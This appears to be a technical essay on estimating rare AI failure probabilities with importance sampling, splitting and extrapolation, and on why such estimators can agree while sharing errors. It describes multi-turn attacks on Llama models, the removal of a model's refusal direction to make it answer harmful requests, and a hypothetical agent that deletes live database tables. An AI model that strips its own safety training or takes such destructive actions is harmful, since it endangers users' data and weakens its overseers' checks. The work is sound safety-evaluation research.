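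Orzack and Sober (1993) objected in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that Levins's procedure can't produce independent models, because it requires them to share a biological assumption. They also objected that comparing models with one another is not an empirical test. This second objection has less force against importance sampling and splitting, since both run the AI model and observe what it does. It applies more directly to extrapolation, which depends on the shape of a curve beyond the observed data.

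In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Schupbach accepts that the methods in most scientific examples are not independent, but argues that they don't have to be. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jiggling in water. He suspected that their unusual shape was responsible, so he tried pollen from other plants, which moved in the same way. He then tried powdered minerals, which also moved, and this ruled out a life force in organic matter as the cause. The experiments were so similar that a flaw in one would probably have affected the others, but they were still useful because each eliminated a rival explanation of the motion. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited such experiments as evidence that the motion came from invisible movements within the liquid.

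On this account, a new method adds support for an explanation if it would probably give the same result as the earlier methods when that explanation is true, and a different result when a particular rival is true. Schupbach derives from Bayes' rule that, if the two explanations can't both be true, how much support the method adds depends on how plausible the rival was beforehand and how well it fit the earlier results.

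The same reasoning shows which third estimate a developer should want. Take the case in which two estimates agree and shared errors account for half of the wrong pairs. The probabilities are now 0.74 that the pair is accurate, 0.25 that it has a shared error, and 0.01 that separate errors happened to match. A third estimate then agrees with the other two:

- If it depends on the same faulty component, it would match a pair with the shared error as often as an accurate pair. The probability of accuracy rises only to 0.75, and no number of further estimates of this kind could raise it any higher.
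- If it avoids that component, and would match a wrong pair only 5% of the time, the probability rises to 0.98.

These figures assume that the third method would match an accurate pair 90% of the time. If it were much cruder and matched an accurate pair only half the time, but still avoided the faulty component, a match would raise the probability to 0.97. A crude method with different assumptions can therefore be a better check than a precise one that shares the pair's assumptions.

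Schupbach's approach works best when the developer can list the likely rival explanations. An error that nobody has thought of is covered only by a catch-all term in the calculation, and agreement reduces its probability only if the new method happens to avoid it.

Philosophers still disagree about how far this applies to models. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that one well-known defense of robustness needs a kind of probabilistic independence that models can't have. A reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, concedes this, and also that a result can be false even if a whole set of models implies it, but maintains that showing a result to be robust still has benefits. Given these concessions, a developer can't justify the 5% figure in the calculation above just by using several methods.

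### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers have tested the independence assumption directly. In N-version programming, several people write a program from the same specification, and a vote decides between their outputs. The method is supposed to be reliable because different programmers should make different mistakes. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest in it has revived now that language models make extra versions cheap.

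For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. To be accepted, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million further inputs and compared their outputs with those of a more thoroughly tested program.

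Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they failed together far more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, which is worse than any of them did, the chance of seeing even one such input in a million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000 if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level.

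They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. Rare-event estimators could be wrong together for the same reason if some failures are hard for every method to find.

The experiment covered only one task, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs that failed on the same input did not necessarily give the same wrong answer. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described it inaccurately.

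Knight and Leveson also point out that two earlier experiments treated an output as correct whenever two programs agreed on it, so the experiments could not have detected an error that both programs made. A developer who uses agreement between estimators to show that they are accurate likewise cannot detect an error that the estimators share.

Independence is even harder to test when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on one input in 100 million. To show with 95% confidence that joint failures are no more common than this, an engineer would need to run about 300 million tests without a joint failure.

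### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers sometimes support a safety claim with two separate arguments, or legs, hoping that one will hold if the other fails. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds that high confidence is hard to justify when every part of a single argument must be true, and suggests that diverse arguments like these might help with AI systems.

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculate how much a second leg of argument adds to confidence that a system fails on fewer than one in a thousand of the occasions when it has to act. One leg is 4,602 tests without a failure. It depends on the test oracle, which, like a judge, decides whether each output is correct. The other leg is a formal check that the system meets its specification, and it depends on the specification being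 right. Littlewood and Wright assume the worst case, in which a faulty oracle never reports a failure and any system passes the check against a wrong specification.

In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves a probability of 0.12 that the claim is false, and the two together reduce it to 0.045. A reviewer who treated the legs as independent and multiplied the two probabilities would get 0.014, about a third of the correct value.

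Another example varies only how much doubt the two legs share. In both versions, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the tests and the formal check succeed with identical results. If the oracle is correct whenever the specification is wrong, the remaining probability that the claim is false is 0.00022. If the oracle is always wrong in those cases, the probability is 0.098, about 450 times higher.

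Good results can reduce confidence. In one calculation, a reviewer is 99.6% confident in the claim and then sees 17,921 tests without a failure. Confidence falls to 67%, because a faulty oracle could also explain the lack of failures. The probability that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%, which makes a wrong specification and an unsafe system more likely too. In another calculation, successful tests alone give a confidence of 99.96%, but adding a successful formal check lowers it to 96.7%, even though the check alone would have raised confidence. Littlewood and Wright found these cases by searching for unusual combinations of beliefs, and they leave open whether real experts would ever hold such beliefs.

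Agreement between estimators can also be suspiciously close. If two accurate estimates come from separate samples and each has a relative standard error of 17%, they will be within 0.1% of each other only about 0.3% of the time. Such a close match is a reason to check whether the two methods accidentally shared samples or part of a calculation.

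## Can estimators agree because they use the same progress score?

The three matching estimates of 10⁻⁶ for the database agent all relied on the same progress score, the number of stages completed. This score tracked the only route to the failure. If a model can also fail without raising the score, every method that depends on the score can miss the same failures, and the estimates will still match.

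### A second route to the same failure

Suppose the test environment also contains a cleanup script whose settings mistakenly point to the live database. An agent that runs the script deletes live tables without the password. This happens with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, and only in runs where the agent has not found the password, so the score stays at zero. The target probability is now 10⁻⁵, and nine in ten failures come from the script.

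Splitting starts with 10,000 runs. The chance that none of them uses the script is (1 − 9 × 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 91%. In that case, the later copies never use the script either, because they all descend from runs that found the password, and the developer gets about 10⁻⁶, as before. In the other 9% of cases, at least one original run fails through the script. Each original run represents 1/10,000 of the total probability, so the estimate is then about 10⁻⁴. The estimate is never close to the true value of 10⁻⁵, because it is usually ten times too low and occasionally ten times too high.

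The importance sampling proposal raises the probability of each stage from 0.01 to 0.5. It also makes the script about half as likely, because half of the runs now find the password. A sample of 1,000 runs misses the script 99.5% of the time. When it does, all the failures in the sample have the same weight, 8 × 10⁻⁶, so checking for uneven weights would not reveal the problem.

The extrapolated line also gives 10⁻⁶, because a run that uses the script counts as a run with no stages completed. A developer who had the judge check all of the million plain runs behind the line would find about nine failures. But fitting the line requires only the scores, so if judging is expensive, the developer might check only the highest-scoring runs. If both routes were a thousand times rarer, even checking every run would almost certainly find no failures.

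| Method | Chance of missing the script | Estimate if it misses | Estimate otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, 1,000 runs | 99.5% | 10⁻⁶ | about 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Splitting, 10,000 starting runs | 91% | 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁴ |
| Weighted ensemble, 10,000 places | at least 95% | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ or more |
| Extrapolation from the score | 100% | 10⁻⁶ | – |

### Right on average, low most of the time

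These figures are consistent with the proof by Liu and colleagues that weighted ensemble sampling is unbiased whatever score it uses. The proof concerns the mean over infinitely many repeats, and here that mean is correct. For splitting, an average of 0.09 original runs per repeat use the script, and each adds 10⁻⁴ to the estimate, contributing 9 × 10⁻⁶ to the mean. The password route adds the other 10⁻⁶. The median estimate is still ten times too low because a few very high estimates supply most of the mean.

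The error bar is misleading for the same reason. A developer whose runs all miss the script would calculate a relative standard error of 17%, and the true probability would be more than 50 of those standard errors from the estimate. The real relative standard error is about 300%, but the developer can't see this from the sample until it contains a script failure.

Repeating the calculation helps only slowly. There is a 41% chance that ten repeats would all miss the script, and their close agreement would then look reassuring. A 95% chance of seeing the script at least once takes about 33 repeats, or 330,000 starting runs, which is as many as plain Monte Carlo would need. For a relative standard error of 17%, splitting would need about 3 million starting runs, compared with 3.3 million for plain Monte Carlo. The score saves little because it speeds up only the route that contributes a tenth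 of the probability.

Splitting is unbiased here only if the judge also checks the runs whose progress score stays at zero. The basic version discards these runs, on the assumption that no run can fail without completing the stages. The mean of its estimates is therefore 10⁻⁶, and averaging more repeats would not remove the bias.

### Two channels and three scores

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, studied the same effect in a physical simulation. Their algorithm keeps 100 random paths. It repeatedly replaces the path whose highest score so far is lowest with a partial copy of another path, then continues the copy at random. They prove that the estimate is unbiased for any score and any number of paths. They also show that it can look biased when the algorithm is run too few times, which earlier splitting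 researchers had called "apparent bias".

In Bréhier and colleagues' main test, a particle moves at random in a landscape with two valleys, and the rare event is that it reaches the second valley before falling back into the first. An upper and a lower channel connect the valleys. They tried three scores: distance from the start, closeness to the target, and horizontal position. At the lowest temperature in their table, they repeated the whole calculation six million times with each score, then recalculated the mean without the 1,000 largest results.

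| Score | Mean of all repeats | Mean without the largest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Closeness to the target | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Horizontal position | 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The best estimate of the true probability is 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹, from the score with the smallest fluctuations. Without their largest results, the other two scores give estimates within 10% of each other, but both are six to seven times too low. The same happened at two higher temperatures, where the event is more common, but the error was smaller. With only a few thousand repeats, a developer could easily see two scores agree and the third differ, and would reject the nearly correct estimate if they went with the majority.

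The two channels explain the error. The upper channel carries about three quarters of the probability. With horizontal position as the score, 99% of the repeats that reached the event did so only through the lower channel. About one in 2,500 reached it only through the upper channel, and their estimates averaged 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, more than 2,000 times the true value. With distance from the start as the score, about half of the successful repeats used each channel.

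Bréhier and colleagues also tested a landscape in which one parameter determines whether one or two paths lead to the target. With one path, four scores gave similarly steady estimates. With two paths, estimates from the horizontal score fluctuated far more than those from the other three. The event's probability was about the same in both cases, which suggests that the second path caused the extra fluctuation.

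They recommend repeating the calculation with several scores until the confidence intervals overlap. In an even colder version of the first landscape, the intervals still did not overlap after six million repeats, a correct sign that the estimates were unreliable. But overlap between only the closeness and horizontal scores would have been weak evidence, because both favored the lower channel. The check works best when the scores favor different routes.

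By their criterion, a good score keeps the mix of routes roughly constant as the level rises. The stage count for the database agent fails this criterion, because the script accounts for 90% of all failures but none of the runs with a score above zero.

### Errors that repeats do not remove

A score can also cause a real bias if the algorithm makes a false assumption about how the score changes. Haji-Akbari (2017), in *Forward-Flux Sampling with Jumpy Order Parameters*, found such a bias in simulations of freezing. Forward-flux sampling is a form of splitting that sets milestones along a score, in this case the number of atoms or molecules in the largest crystal. This number jumps when two crystals merge, sometimes past the next milestone. The conventional method starts the next stage only from states at or near the current milestone, so it leaves out states that have jumped well beyond it.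 Those states are the closest to freezing, so leaving them out makes the estimated rate too low.

The same error could occur with the database agent. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs find the password, and one of them has also entered the live database by the time the developer records the score. About one of the other 99 enters it later, so the probability of entering the database is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the developer leaves out the run that jumped ahead, the estimate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, half the correct value. If runs are left out at later stages too, the errors multiply.

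Haji-Akbari compared the conventional method with a corrected version that uses every state and records which milestones were skipped. For one model of water at 230 K, the conventional method gave a freezing rate about 300 times lower than the corrected version. In a partial calculation for a more detailed water model, the rates differed by a factor of nearly 6,000. The two methods did not differ significantly for a simple model of atoms.

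Haji-Akbari could also simulate the first water model directly at 210 K, where freezing is much more frequent. Direct simulation and both versions of the method agreed there to within a factor of 1.4. That agreement did not indicate the 300-fold gap at 230 K. The larger gaps were measured only between two versions of splitting, because direct simulation was impractical in those cases.

*Studying Rare Events using Forward-Flux Sampling* (2019) adds that a score can also jump because researchers record it at coarse time steps. This is likely to be a problem for AI agents, since a single tool call can complete several stages. Weighted ensemble sampling avoids this particular bias because it sorts each partial run by its current score, regardless of how the run reached that score.

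Ties can cause a similar bias when a score has only a few possible values, as stage counts and judges' grades often do. In a one-dimensional test, Bréhier and colleagues deleted exactly one path at each step, even when several tied for the lowest score. The estimate was 1.4 × 10⁻¹², with a 95% confidence interval only 7% wide, but the true probability was 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Two teams that used the same faulty code would agree closely on a value about 86 times too low.

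### Do language-model estimates share this error?

Liu and colleagues report results in which this may have happened. They estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful answer to selected requests. One method was the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues say adapts its proposal toward higher-scoring outputs. Another was weighted ensemble sampling with the evaluator's harmfulness score as the progress score. They also tried the version that starts with the model's internal activations and later switches to the harmfulness score. Each method used 1,024 samples per estimate, and the table gives averages over five repeats.

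| Type of request | Plain Monte Carlo, 10,000 runs | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble, harmfulness score | Weighted ensemble, activations first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 1.77% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 2.06% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.40% | 0.31% |

For disinformation and for hate, importance sampling and the first weighted ensemble agree to within 4%, but both are between 31% and 46% too low. Grouping by activations reduces the error to about 15%. A shared weakness in the score would produce this pattern, since the harmfulness score provides little information early in an answer. But the evidence is limited. With only five repeats, the pattern could be due to chance. Both estimates were too high for illegal goods, and the results don't show which harmful answers the methods missed. These failures are also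 common enough to count directly.

Yang and colleagues describe what a guiding score needs in terms of recall, the share of the failure's probability that falls in the high-scoring region, and precision, the share of that region's probability that consists of failures. They conclude that high recall is necessary and high precision is optional. Low precision only wastes samples, but if low recall makes the search miss a group of failures, the penalty that keeps the importance weights even can't recover them.

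Recall also predicts the size of the shared error. The stage count has a recall of 10%, because only a tenth of the failure probability comes from runs that complete any stages. A typical estimate is roughly the recall multiplied by the target probability, or 10⁻⁶. Any number of methods could agree on this value if they all depend on the stage count and usually miss the script. The developer can't measure recall from the failures these methods find, because nearly all of those failures took the password route, so recall would appear to be about 100%.

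### Correcting for recall

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, try to measure recall and correct for it. They estimate how often users would get a language model to break its safety rules if a small fraction of them were attackers. One model attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over 20 turns, and a third model, Llama Guard, judged the replies. This produced 40,320 labeled records. The progress score comes from Llama Guard's internal activations, and splitting estimates the probability that a reply scores above a threshold. The correction is then

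P(failure) = P(high score) × precision / recall

The formula holds because both P(high score) × precision and P(failure) × recall equal the probability that a reply scores highly and is also a failure. In the two-route example, if a high score means completing all three stages, P(high score) is 10⁻⁶, precision is 1 and recall is 0.1, so the formula gives the correct 10⁻⁵. But the developer would need a labeled set of failures in which the script appeared in its true proportion.

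The choice of score greatly affected the error. A score based on the main direction of variation in the activations had an average error of 2.6%, while one based on distance from a cluster of known failures had an error of 56.6%. The second type had worked well on an earlier test with images of handwritten digits, where five scores all came within 0.3% of a true average failure rate of 0.40%. Agreement between scores was therefore a good sign for the images, but a score's success there did not show that it would work on a language model.

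The 2.6% figure needs care because the reference probabilities are themselves uncertain. Their bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times, extend an average of 27.9% on either side. Wang and colleagues say the result shows agreement within this uncertainty and that the references are not ground truth. If these are 95% intervals, even a perfect estimate from separate data would typically differ from the reference by about 11%. The closer match suggests the estimate and the reference share some data. If the same labeled records supplied the precision, the recall and the reference, the match would mainly show that splitting had correctly measured the share of high-scoring replies.

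The correction also depends on the kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues applied the precision and recall measured on the first attack method to a different one, the error was about 42%. Measuring precision and recall again on the new attacks reduced the error to 2.9%. A developer could repeat the measurement only for attacks they already had examples of.

Their statistical guarantee doesn't cover missed routes either. The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the probability that splitting is used to measure. It doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below that probability, and an estimate that misses a route is usually too low.

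### Can a developer learn a better score?

The ideal score is a partial run's probability of ending in failure, which covers every route by definition. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (Rolland and Simonnet, 2014) found that, in tests on simple models, this score kept the variance close to its theoretical ideal, while a simpler linear score changed the variance considerably. A natural response to the two-route example is therefore to train a model to predict failure and use its predictions as the score.

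Training examples are hard to find. The database agent fails about once in 100,000 plain runs, so collecting 100 failures takes about ten million runs. Those runs alone would estimate the target probability with a relative standard error of 10%, without any score. The developer could collect failures faster by splitting with the stage count, but almost all of them would use the password route. A model trained on them would learn to recognize that route and would have no examples of the script. Yang and colleagues note that, in general, learning such a score is itself a rare-event problem.

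*Foresight* (2026) avoids the shortage for certain random processes by starting in the failure region, simulating the process as it moves away, and reversing the paths. This yields many examples of how a failure comes about. But the method requires sampling failures in their correct proportions, and a developer still looking for a language model's unknown failures has no way to do that.

The same work shows that reading the failure probability directly from a trained model gives a biased answer if the model's predictions are miscalibrated. Using the predictions only as scores to guide sampling keeps the estimate unbiased, as long as every score is positive, but a typical estimate can still be far too low.

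Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a method by Zhao and colleagues, uses a learned score, called a twist, to guide a language model's choice of tokens and to determine which partial responses to copy. The method therefore combines a proposal with a form of splitting. In the tests on Llama-3.1-8B above, it gave the lowest estimate for all three types of request. Its estimate for hate and harassment was 0.79%, compared with 3.79% from plain Monte Carlo, and it found no failures for illegal goods in any of the five repeats. Yang and colleagues point out that the method trains on examples of the failure, which are scarce when the failure is rare. A 2026 extension, adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo, is also a proposal-based method in Liu and colleagues' classification.

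Even with a perfect score, a typical estimate can be far from the truth if there are too few paths. Bréhier and colleagues describe a limiting case in which the estimate divided by the true probability p follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. With n paths, the median of this ratio is exp(−σ²/2), where σ² = −ln(p)/n. For p = 10⁻⁹ and 100 paths, the median estimate is about 10% too low. With 10 paths, it is about a third of the true value, although the approximation is less reliable with so few paths.

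A score can still be useful without predicting the failure probability accurately, as long as it separates partial runs that are more likely to end in failure from the rest. The activations did this better than the harmfulness score in most of the tests by Liu and colleagues. A learned score could also detect a new route to failure if it resembles known ones. For example, the agent's activations might look similar whenever it is about to delete live data, whether it uses a password or a script. The developer could test this by checking whether the score rises on script failures, but would first need to find some using a method that doesn't depend on the score.

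## Can they agree because they draw on the same proposal model?

Two teams can use different estimators and still sample from the same proposal model. If that model rarely generates one of the routes to failure, both teams will usually miss that route and report the same low estimate. The standard check on importance sampling doesn't detect this error.

### What a missing route does to the weights

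Yang and colleagues call the two parts of the variance "event scarcity" and "weight dispersion". Event scarcity, (1 − r)/r, is large when few of the proposal's runs fail. Weight dispersion, χ²/r, is large when the proposal makes some failures much more likely but not others. A proposal has good coverage if its failures occur in the same proportions as the original model's.

The proposal for the database agent has poor coverage because it doesn't raise the rate of failures caused by the cleanup script, which account for nine tenths of the original model's failures. About 12.5% of the proposal's runs fail, so event scarcity is only 7. But the script causes only about one in 27,000 of those failures, which makes χ² about 22,000 and weight dispersion about 178,000, compared with 1/p, or 100,000, for plain Monte Carlo. The proposal therefore needs 1.8 times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo for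 the same precision, even though its runs fail 12,500 times as often as the original model's.

Developers usually look for uneven weights by calculating the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the actual ones. For the failures in a sample, it is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Dividing the effective sample size by the number of failures gives a ratio that equals 1 when all the weights are the same. As the number of runs grows, the ratio approaches 1/(1 + χ²), which is about 0.00005 for the database agent. But in the 99.5% of 1,000-run samples that miss the script, the ratio is exactly 1. In the other 0.5%, a script failure with a weight of about 2 outweighs all the password failures, and the effective sample size drops from 125 to about 1.

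The check fails because the largest weights belong to the failures that the proposal is least likely to produce. Yang and colleagues show the same problem in a toy example where the proposal favors one side of the failure region. Most batches miss the other side, so the χ² calculated from them is far too low. Yang and colleagues still use the effective sample size to adjust training, but they warn that it doesn't guarantee that the proposal covers failures nobody has seen.

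If ten teams each draw 1,000 runs from this proposal, there is a 96% chance that none sees the script. Their estimates would then scatter by about 8% around a tenth of the true probability. To have a 95% chance of seeing the script at least once, they would need about 660,000 runs in total, twice as many as with plain Monte Carlo.

Yang and colleagues observed some of these effects in language models. They trained a proposal to make GPT-2 produce the word "connect", then used it to estimate the probability of broader events that other words could also satisfy. The proposal had not been trained to produce these other words, and the error grew as they added more of them. In another trial, they trained a proposal to imitate the highest-scoring outputs in each batch. It concentrated on those outputs, and its estimates were far too low.

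### Counterexamples from probability theory

Mathematicians found such failures long before anyone applied importance sampling to language models. Large deviations theory describes the most likely way for a rare event to happen, so a natural proposal makes this way typical. In *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, Glasserman and Wang (1997) proved that the variance under such a proposal can shrink more slowly than that of plain Monte Carlo, grow as the event becomes rarer, or be infinite. A common feature of their examples is that the event can happen in more than one way.

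Suppose that a failure occurs when the average of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is above 0.4 or below −0.45. The upper route has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the lower route 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. If the proposal moves the mean of each draw to 0.4, half of the runs take the upper route, but only about one in 10¹⁷ takes the lower one. A run that takes the lower route has a weight of over 10¹¹, so the variance of a single run's contribution is about 2.7 million, compared with 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ for plain Monte Carlo.

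In practice nobody would see such a run, so the estimates would cluster about 10% below the true value. A developer might accept an error of that size. The missed route accounts for only a tenth of the probability here, compared with nine tenths for the database agent.

Glasserman and Wang's remedy is to give explicit weight to the less likely paths. *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* (Chan and Lai, 2007) uses mixtures of several proposals. In the normal example, a developer could draw half the runs with the mean at 0.4 and half with it at −0.45, and no failure would have a large weight. This works only because both routes are known in advance. With a language model, the developer would have to discover the second route before adding a proposal for it.

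### Unsafe versions of the target model

A proposal is often the target model with some of its safety training undone. To study harmful requests, Angell and colleagues average the model's internal activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is called the refusal direction, and removing part of it from the activations makes the model refuse less often.

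They found that, for most requests, importance sampling estimates from 1,000 samples of the proposal were close to plain Monte Carlo estimates from 10,000 samples. Overall, they report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including for probabilities near 10⁻⁴. They also estimated how often two models flatter the user or make up facts, using 20 leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain Monte Carlo at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for flattery, the rarer trait.

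These results are good evidence about failures that plain Monte Carlo can also find, but they provide little information about rarer ones. A reference probability of 10⁻³ is based on ten failures in 10,000 plain samples and has a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. Angell and colleagues also leave out requests with no failures in their 10,000 samples. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has a 90% chance of being left out, and if it is included, its reference value is at least ten times too high.

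Some of their estimates are far too small for any reference to confirm. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for the model Phi-4 is 5.0 × 10⁻¹². Rewording the request slightly raises it to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The first figure may be right, since wording can matter a great deal, but it could also be much too low if the proposal model rarely gives the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 would give. A second estimate from the same proposal model could be too low for the same reason, so it could not settle the question.

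Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst risk among new requests. They split 7,725 reworded requests into an evaluation set (30%) and a deployment set (70%), and the forecast from the evaluation set matched the deployment set well. But the values in both sets appear to be importance sampling estimates from the same kind of proposal, so the match mainly tests the forecasting step. They also checked some of the rewordings with the highest estimates by plain sampling, and found harmful answers at about the expected rate. However, if the proposal had missed the main way a reworded request leads to a harmful answer, the estimate would have been low and they would not have checked that request.

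### Two estimators built on one unsafe model

Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, also uses a version of the target model without its refusal direction, but it doesn't use importance weights. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to each possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities. The method mixes the logits of the two models:

mixed logit = α × original logit + (1 − α) × unsafe logit

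This is the unsafe model at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. A developer measures the failure rate at values of α where failures are still common. The logarithm of the rate tends to fall linearly as α rises, so the developer extends the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's failure rate.

The original test of the method used Qwen 3 4B and harmful prompts that the model had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to tell which of these prompts would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000 runs. The method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it did better than importance sampling from the same unsafe model. However, the test measured only how well each method ranked the prompts, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too low would have scored as well as one whose estimates were accurate.

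One critic of the method invented an example about insults. The original model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million runs and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, so the target probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows what happens if the unsafe model's probabilities are 10% for "numbskull" and 10⁻⁷ for "buffoon", and the two models otherwise agree.

| Share of the original model, α | Probability of "numbskull" | Probability of "buffoon" |
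|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.75 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

"Buffoon" becomes the more common insult only when α exceeds about 0.86, where a developer would need roughly 100,000 runs to see an insult of either kind. With 100 runs at each value of α, the method stops at around 0.25 or 0.3 because no more failures appear, and almost every insult up to that point is "numbskull". Apart from sampling noise, a line fitted to values of α from 0 to 0.25 gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

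Importance sampling from the unsafe model gives nearly the same answer. A thousand runs contain about 100 cases of "numbskull", each with a weight of 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is 10⁻⁶. The sample has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a "buffoon". Since all the weights are equal, the effective sample size again looks perfect. The two estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of each other, which counts as agreement by the earlier rule. Both are about ten times too low because the unsafe model almost never produces "buffoon", and neither extrapolating nor reweighting can correct for that.

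Mixing in the original model at each token, as Angell and colleagues do, reduces the variance. If the proposal takes half of each token's probability from the original model, "buffoon" has a weight of about 2 instead of 100, and the variance falls from about 90 times to about twice that of plain Monte Carlo. A typical estimate doesn't improve, because "buffoon" still appears in only about 0.5% of 1,000-run samples.

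The critic suggests a different proposal, which limits how many times more likely any token can become than under the original model. With a limit of 10,000, "numbskull" can rise to at most 1% and "buffoon" to at most 10%. An unsafe model trained to insult as often as possible within this limit would do best by raising both words to their maximum. Every insult would then have a weight of 10⁻⁴, and the estimate would be the correct 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The limit prevents one easy failure from crowding out the others, although the model still has to learn during training that "buffoon" is an insult.

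### Comparing proposals with a billion answers

To measure coverage directly, researchers need a large set of failures sampled from the original model. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built such a set by drawing 50 million short answers from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, for each of 20 real user prompts, a billion answers in all. They used simple text rules to label every answer for seven behaviors, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or repeating a word three times in a row. From the prompt and behavior pairs with at least 500 examples, they chose 21 tasks with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹. For each task, they kept 250 examples hidden from the methods under test.

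They score a proposal with two versions of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Here p_S is the original model's distribution over failures and q_S is the proposal's:

- **Forward KL** is the average of log(p_S/q_S) over failures from the original model. It is high if the proposal neglects failures that the original produces.
- **Reverse KL** is the average of log(q_S/p_S) over failures from the proposal. It is high if the proposal favors failures that would be unusual for the original.

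The forward and reverse KL divergences are both zero when the proposal matches its target perfectly. For the database agent's proposal, the forward KL is 8.9 and the reverse KL is 2.3, using natural logarithms. Xun and colleagues show that an importance sampling estimate can't be lower than the true probability multiplied by exp(−reverse KL), if the reverse KL is calculated from the same sample. The typical estimate for the database agent is exactly at this limit, a tenth of the true probability.

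A developer can't use this limit as a safety check, because calculating the reverse KL requires the target probability. Using the mistaken estimate of 10⁻⁶ instead would give a reverse KL of zero, the best possible value. Forward KL is no easier to obtain, since it requires failures drawn from the original model.

Xun and colleagues compared methods that train a model on examples of the behavior with methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged and either write a system prompt asking for the behavior or steer the activations. Each proposal had to show the behavior in at least 10% of its answers and use no more than twice as much compute per answer as the original model. They measured the compute needed to build a proposal by counting how many times the method generated or scored an answer.

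No method was both cheap and faithful. Prompting and steering stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences, when their divergences were still high. The simplest form of training, fine-tuning on genuine examples, kept improving and caught up after about a million. None of the more elaborate training methods clearly beat it. These are the results for one task, in which the model had to swear while explaining the phrase "get sandbagged":

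| Proposal | Inferences to build | Forward KL, capped at 50 | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on genuine examples | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Selected system prompt | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Steering | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

The fine-tuned model wrote ordinary explanations that happened to include a swear word, much like the genuine examples, while the steered model produced gibberish containing a swear word. A judge that checks only for the word would count both as failures.

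Steering's success depended more on the kind of behavior than on how rare it was. On the small model, steering always reached the 10% threshold for swearing, dashes, repeated words and Chinese characters, but never for goblins, mentions of ChatGPT or phrases like "it's not X, it's Y". Combining a proposal with the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, lowered both the forward and reverse KL divergences for every method that Xun and colleagues tried it on. Using a mixture of up to 16 system prompts instead of the single best prompt lowered the forward KL and left the reverse KL about the same, so the mixture covered more of the genuine failures.

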